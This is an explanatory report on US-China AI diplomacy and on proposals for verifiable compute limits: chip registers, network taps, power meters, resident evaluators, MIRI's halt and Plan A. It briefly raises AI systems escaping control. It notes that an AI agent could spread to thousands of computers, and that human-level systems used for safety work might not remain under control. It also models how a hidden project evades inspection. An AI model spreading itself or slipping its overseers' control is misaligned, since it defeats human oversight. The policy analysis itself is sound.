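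Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that he saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability outlast the friendship between the two leaders. The Geneva talks ended after one meeting, so regular contact would be progress.

There are good reasons to expect less from a link between Washington and Beijing. The Soviet Union and the United States set up theirs after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. China has also been unwilling to answer in a crisis. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials had trouble reaching anyone in Beijing for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has sometimes withheld contact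 when it was angry, and doing so would make a warning system useless when it was needed. An AI agent could also spread to thousands of computers while officials were exchanging messages, which nuclear weapons could not do.

Both views fit the record so far, because they are mainly about what will happen next. The channel reduces the danger that an accident leads to a conflict. It does not reduce the pressure to build more powerful systems, and Trump's wish to leave AI exactly where it is suggests that, in September at least, he wanted nothing beyond the channel. The clearest sign of a change would be a published definition of an incident, followed by a report of an incident that one government had reason to hide.

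### Miami and the new Congress

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 6 December, trade was expected to be the main topic. The September summit had extended the trade truce by only two months, and officials still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods. The G20 summit itself is unlikely to produce rules on AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States was emptying the G20's agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

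A modest result is possible, because some useful steps would require little of either side. The leaders could put the military promise in writing, which would show whether Xi understands it as Bessent does. They could also set a date for the next dialogue. A promise to slow development would be a much larger step, and neither government has prepared its public for one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The president will still conduct the talks. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so Democrats could not approve one without many Republicans. But their committees can call officials to testify, and Bessent might have to explain what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

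Congress could do more through domestic law. It could require companies to report serious incidents to the government, which would give American officials reports to share through the channel. It could also write the rule on human involvement into the annual defence bill, which would bind American forces whatever China had promised. Trump could veto either measure. But a Democratic Congress might make a deal harder, since many Democrats want tighter limits on chip sales to China and would object if Trump offered looser ones in return for Chinese promises that nobody could check.

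## Proposals for a verified agreement

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither the United States nor China has explained how even this latest promise will work. Researchers outside government have drafted agreements with binding limits and ways to verify compliance. Most of these drafts start with computing power.

### What an agreement could limit

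Chips are the easiest thing to check, since inspectors can count them. An agreement could cap how many each country owns or require owners to keep them in registered data centres. But the same chips train new models and run finished ones, so a low cap would also hurt hospitals and banks that only want to use the AI they already have.

A limit on training runs caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Companies can still serve customers, but inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. The limit also weakens over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. Kaplan has remarked that such methods have driven most recent progress, which suggests that the limit could weaken quickly.

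A limit on tested capabilities most directly addresses what people fear. Two governments could agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that can help design a new disease. Capabilities are hard to measure, however, and Rendall and colleagues call current assessments imprecise and frequently off target. The limit also takes effect late, since a developer can test a dangerous model only after building it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that even if both sides accept a test result, they may not know whether the test captures the danger.

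Automated AI research is the hardest activity to limit. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict it inside American companies, where an evaluator can talk to the staff. A foreign inspector who knew exactly which model was running would still have to judge whether the code it wrote was meant for a product or for the next model.

### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use some of them alone, some require access for inspectors, and others depend on agreements about the hardware. Baker and colleagues instead divide verification into two tasks, confirming that a rival has described its declared computing accurately and confirming that it has no undeclared computing.

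A register listing every AI chip with its owner and location would help detect undeclared computing. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Older ones have to be traced through sales records, which smuggling has made incomplete. A register would also expose the total size and location of each country's computing power, including any chips its armed forces use. Governments could begin tracking chips now, but the register would not show what anyone does with them.

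A government can photograph large data centres from space without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several methods. The images show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and reveal little that a passer-by could not see. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A thousand chips draw no more power than a large office building, so satellites are a good check only on the biggest projects.

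Power meters inside a data centre give more detail. If the owner declares work that should use 60 megawatts but the meters show 100, the owner would have to explain the difference. The readings show how busy the chips are without revealing the data on them. Baker and colleagues think these meters could be added to existing data centres, though engineers cannot yet predict accurately how much power a given piece of work should use.

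### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare its chips with the register and look for equipment that should not be there. They would also see the building's layout and security. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore advises governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment. Visits need no new technology and could start as soon as both governments agreed to them.

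Inspectors can learn something about what a data centre is used for from its network cables. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions, where the output is mostly text. If an agreement limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. The data centre could still serve customers, but ordinary training would be very slow.

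Features built into the chips could reveal the most. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which can prove what program ran without showing the data to outsiders. But American inspectors would have to trust reports from Huawei chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports from Nvidia chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

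Devices on the network avoid much of this difficulty because they can be simple and both sides can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. An auditor later picks some of the records, and the owner must send the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data match the hashes and comply with the agreed rules. The auditor should learn only the result.

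Random checks can be very effective even if the auditor looks at few records. Suppose breaking the rules would require 10,000 false records, and the auditor checks one record in every thousand. The chance of missing all the false ones is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design along these lines that does not require a chip both countries trust.

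Estimates of how soon network devices could be ready range from months to years. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some in as little as several months. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years for a full monitoring system. The Oxford report allows five years of serious effort before governments can verify rules on data-centre computing. These estimates may not conflict, because building a device takes less time than fitting it to every large data centre and letting experts attack it until both governments trust it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers mostly agree on what a first version should do.

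### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Resident evaluators, like those Anthropic has begun to admit, could notice things that no device records, such as researchers using an untested model to build its successor. This makes them the most promising check on automated research, but they would also see the most secrets, including training methods and plans. An evaluator from an independent organization would be much easier to accept than a Chinese official at Anthropic or an American at DeepSeek.

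One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan wanted Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient method a laboratory discovered, and each could use it in secret. The exchange could therefore make an agreement easier to verify while also giving each government more reason to break it.

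Whistleblowers can expose any kind of violation, including a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and the programmes can work without exposing many secrets if reports are narrow and go to a confidential office. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer in either country who told the other country about a secret state project would risk prosecution for spying. Interviews with staff could also help, though an interviewer may not recognize a lie.

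Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: chip features, network taps, power sensors and similar devices, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A combination can work well even if each layer is unreliable. If three independent layers each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The layers based on people could provide some assurance soon, while those based on hardware still need much research and testing.

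### Which agreements governments could check

The Oxford report compares several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
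| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit belongs in the last row. The Oxford report suggests checking training at a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together. Each country could submit evidence there, and the computers would report whether it met the rules without revealing the evidence to the other side.

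In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines what the two countries could verify and what they could learn from past cooperation. It argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the countries can cooperate. The researchers do not speak for their governments, but officials who wanted to negotiate could build on their work.

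### A halt and a slow climb

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

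*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents a scenario in which the United States makes only good choices and other countries pursue their own interests. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to develop AI together at a controlled speed. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think China might accept because it shares some American fears and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would help it.

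| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Advance as fast as safety allows |
| Limit on models | No training above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | A ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together |
| Chips | Monitored sites for any group larger than 16 H100s | Audited data centres for nearly all chips |
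| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence | Slower progress in methods, with new ideas made public |
| Other countries | Invitations to join, backed by export controls and sanctions | A share of the benefits in return for following the rules |
| End point | Years of proven success in making AI safe | Handing some powers to AI that is judged fully aligned, around 2040 |

MIRI's training limit is very low. DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could lawfully repeat that training run from the start of 2025. The limit on chips complements the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. A university or small company could therefore experiment without inspectors but could not train a large model.

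The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make a limit on computing power ineffective. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough that interviews and intelligence work could cover many of them. Monitoring these people becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

Plan A gives up less, since existing companies continue to train and sell models. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development when systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people. They then use millions of these systems, kept in secure data centres, to work on safety. This is a gamble that AI at that level can do the work and remain under control. Scher and colleagues think that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the safety problem quickly, and may not be safe enough to trust with it.

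Under both proposals, the United States would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback. Giving up the lead is probably necessary to get China's agreement if, as Salib argues, Beijing will never sign a deal that keeps it in second place. But it also makes it very hard to persuade a president who wants to win to accept either plan. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and they suggest starting with information sharing and other steps that require little sacrifice.

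### A hidden project with a tenth of the computing power

How much secret computing power an agreement can tolerate depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a permitted project could finish a training run in 3 months, and a hidden project has a tenth as much computing power. If methods do not improve, the hidden project would need 30 months for the same run.

Now suppose that methods improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study, and that the hidden project can use every improvement at once. Its chips do three times as much useful work at the end of the first year as at the start. Over that year they do as much as 1.8 years of work with the original methods. The project needs 2.5 years' worth, so it finishes after about 14 months. In general, if the run would take H years without progress and methods improve by a factor g each year, the time needed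 in years is

ln(1 + H ln g) / ln g.

The last column of the table applies the formula to a project with 1.5 per cent of the permitted computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that inspectors would miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips.

| Yearly improvement in methods | With a tenth of the computing power | With 1.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 200 months |
| 1.5 times | 21 months | 61 months |
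| 3 times | 14 months | 32 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 19 months |

Faster progress also leaves inspectors less time to find the hidden project. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have a 59 per cent chance within 30 months, but only 35 per cent within 14.

In some ways, the example makes the hidden project look easier than it would be. A real one would also need chips for experiments, and it could not use improvements that other companies kept secret. But the example also assumes that the target stays fixed and that nobody began work before the agreement.

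Plan A calculates that a country using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. That is a much more distant goal than one training run, so this figure and the table can both be right. But any such estimate depends heavily on slowing the improvement of methods. In the table, a project with 1.5 per cent of the computing power needs almost 17 years if methods don't improve, but less than three if they improve threefold each year. For this reason, Plan A tries to rely on more chips instead of better methods, but it also makes new ideas public, which would help a hidden project use them.

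### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats where inspection is impossible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone planned it.

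The idea is attractive because it requires neither a treaty nor trust. A government that feared losing the race would have an alternative to speeding up. The threat of attack might also make leaders more willing to accept inspections, which would reassure their rivals.

But deterrence through sabotage requires much of the same information as an agreement. A government cannot sabotage a project it has not found, and it has to judge when ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack everyone can see, sabotage would be based on a guess about what a rival's software may soon be able to do. An overestimate like the missile gap could lead a government to attack a harmless data centre.

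Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to be most tempted to start a preventive war when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. They still think carefully designed deterrence could be an alternative to racing. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would probably provoke retaliation, whereas a cyberattack that delayed one training run might not.

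The two routes, agreement and deterrence, overlap. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes cooperation that rests partly on the threat of sabotage. MIRI's draft agreement also lets members disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail. But an agreement's inspections and limits would give governments a clearer idea of what they were threatening to stop.

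### Doubts about an agreement

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring may expose cheating but does not give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as its leaders and relative power change. He adds that Plan A is less "trustless" than its supporters suggest, since the parties must trust inspectors, equipment and whoever settles disputes. He is right about motive, so good checks are enough by themselves only if the two governments are already in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

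A country could also withdraw openly, and because both proposals keep the world's chips in existence, it could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might give other countries a decade or more of warning. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using present AI, and relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

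Falling compute needs are a more serious technical problem. If better methods cut the chips needed to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight, and 15 is below MIRI's limit for unmonitored groups of chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

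MIRI proposes banning the research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is open to stricter limits on what researchers may tell each other, but warns that these would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. One reader of the announcement was less worried, estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a limit on chips would slow the research too. Nobody has tested the estimate under a real limit, and an agreement that relied on it would need regular revision.

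Because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, an agreement would have to stop developers from releasing weights above some level of capability. Models already released would remain available, but limits on chips would restrict how widely people could use the largest ones outside monitored sites. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s even if each took only half a byte. That is two more H100s than MIRI's draft allows in an unmonitored group. Smaller models would easily fit within that limit, and their owners could keep improving them.

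Other countries could eventually catch up as well. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer reached the frontier. They expect most governments to join if the two powers lead, because the two can offer access to AI and withhold chips. This is plausible while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories under American or Chinese influence, but it would be less plausible if a developer needed only a few hundred chips to reach the frontier.

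A government could use a system that monitors every large computer and many researchers to control its own people. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair only for someone who expects superintelligence soon, whereas dissidents in either country would face the new surveillance immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only very large amounts of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Those safeguards suit a limit on large training runs far better than a ban on research, because governments could enforce a research ban only by watching individual scientists.
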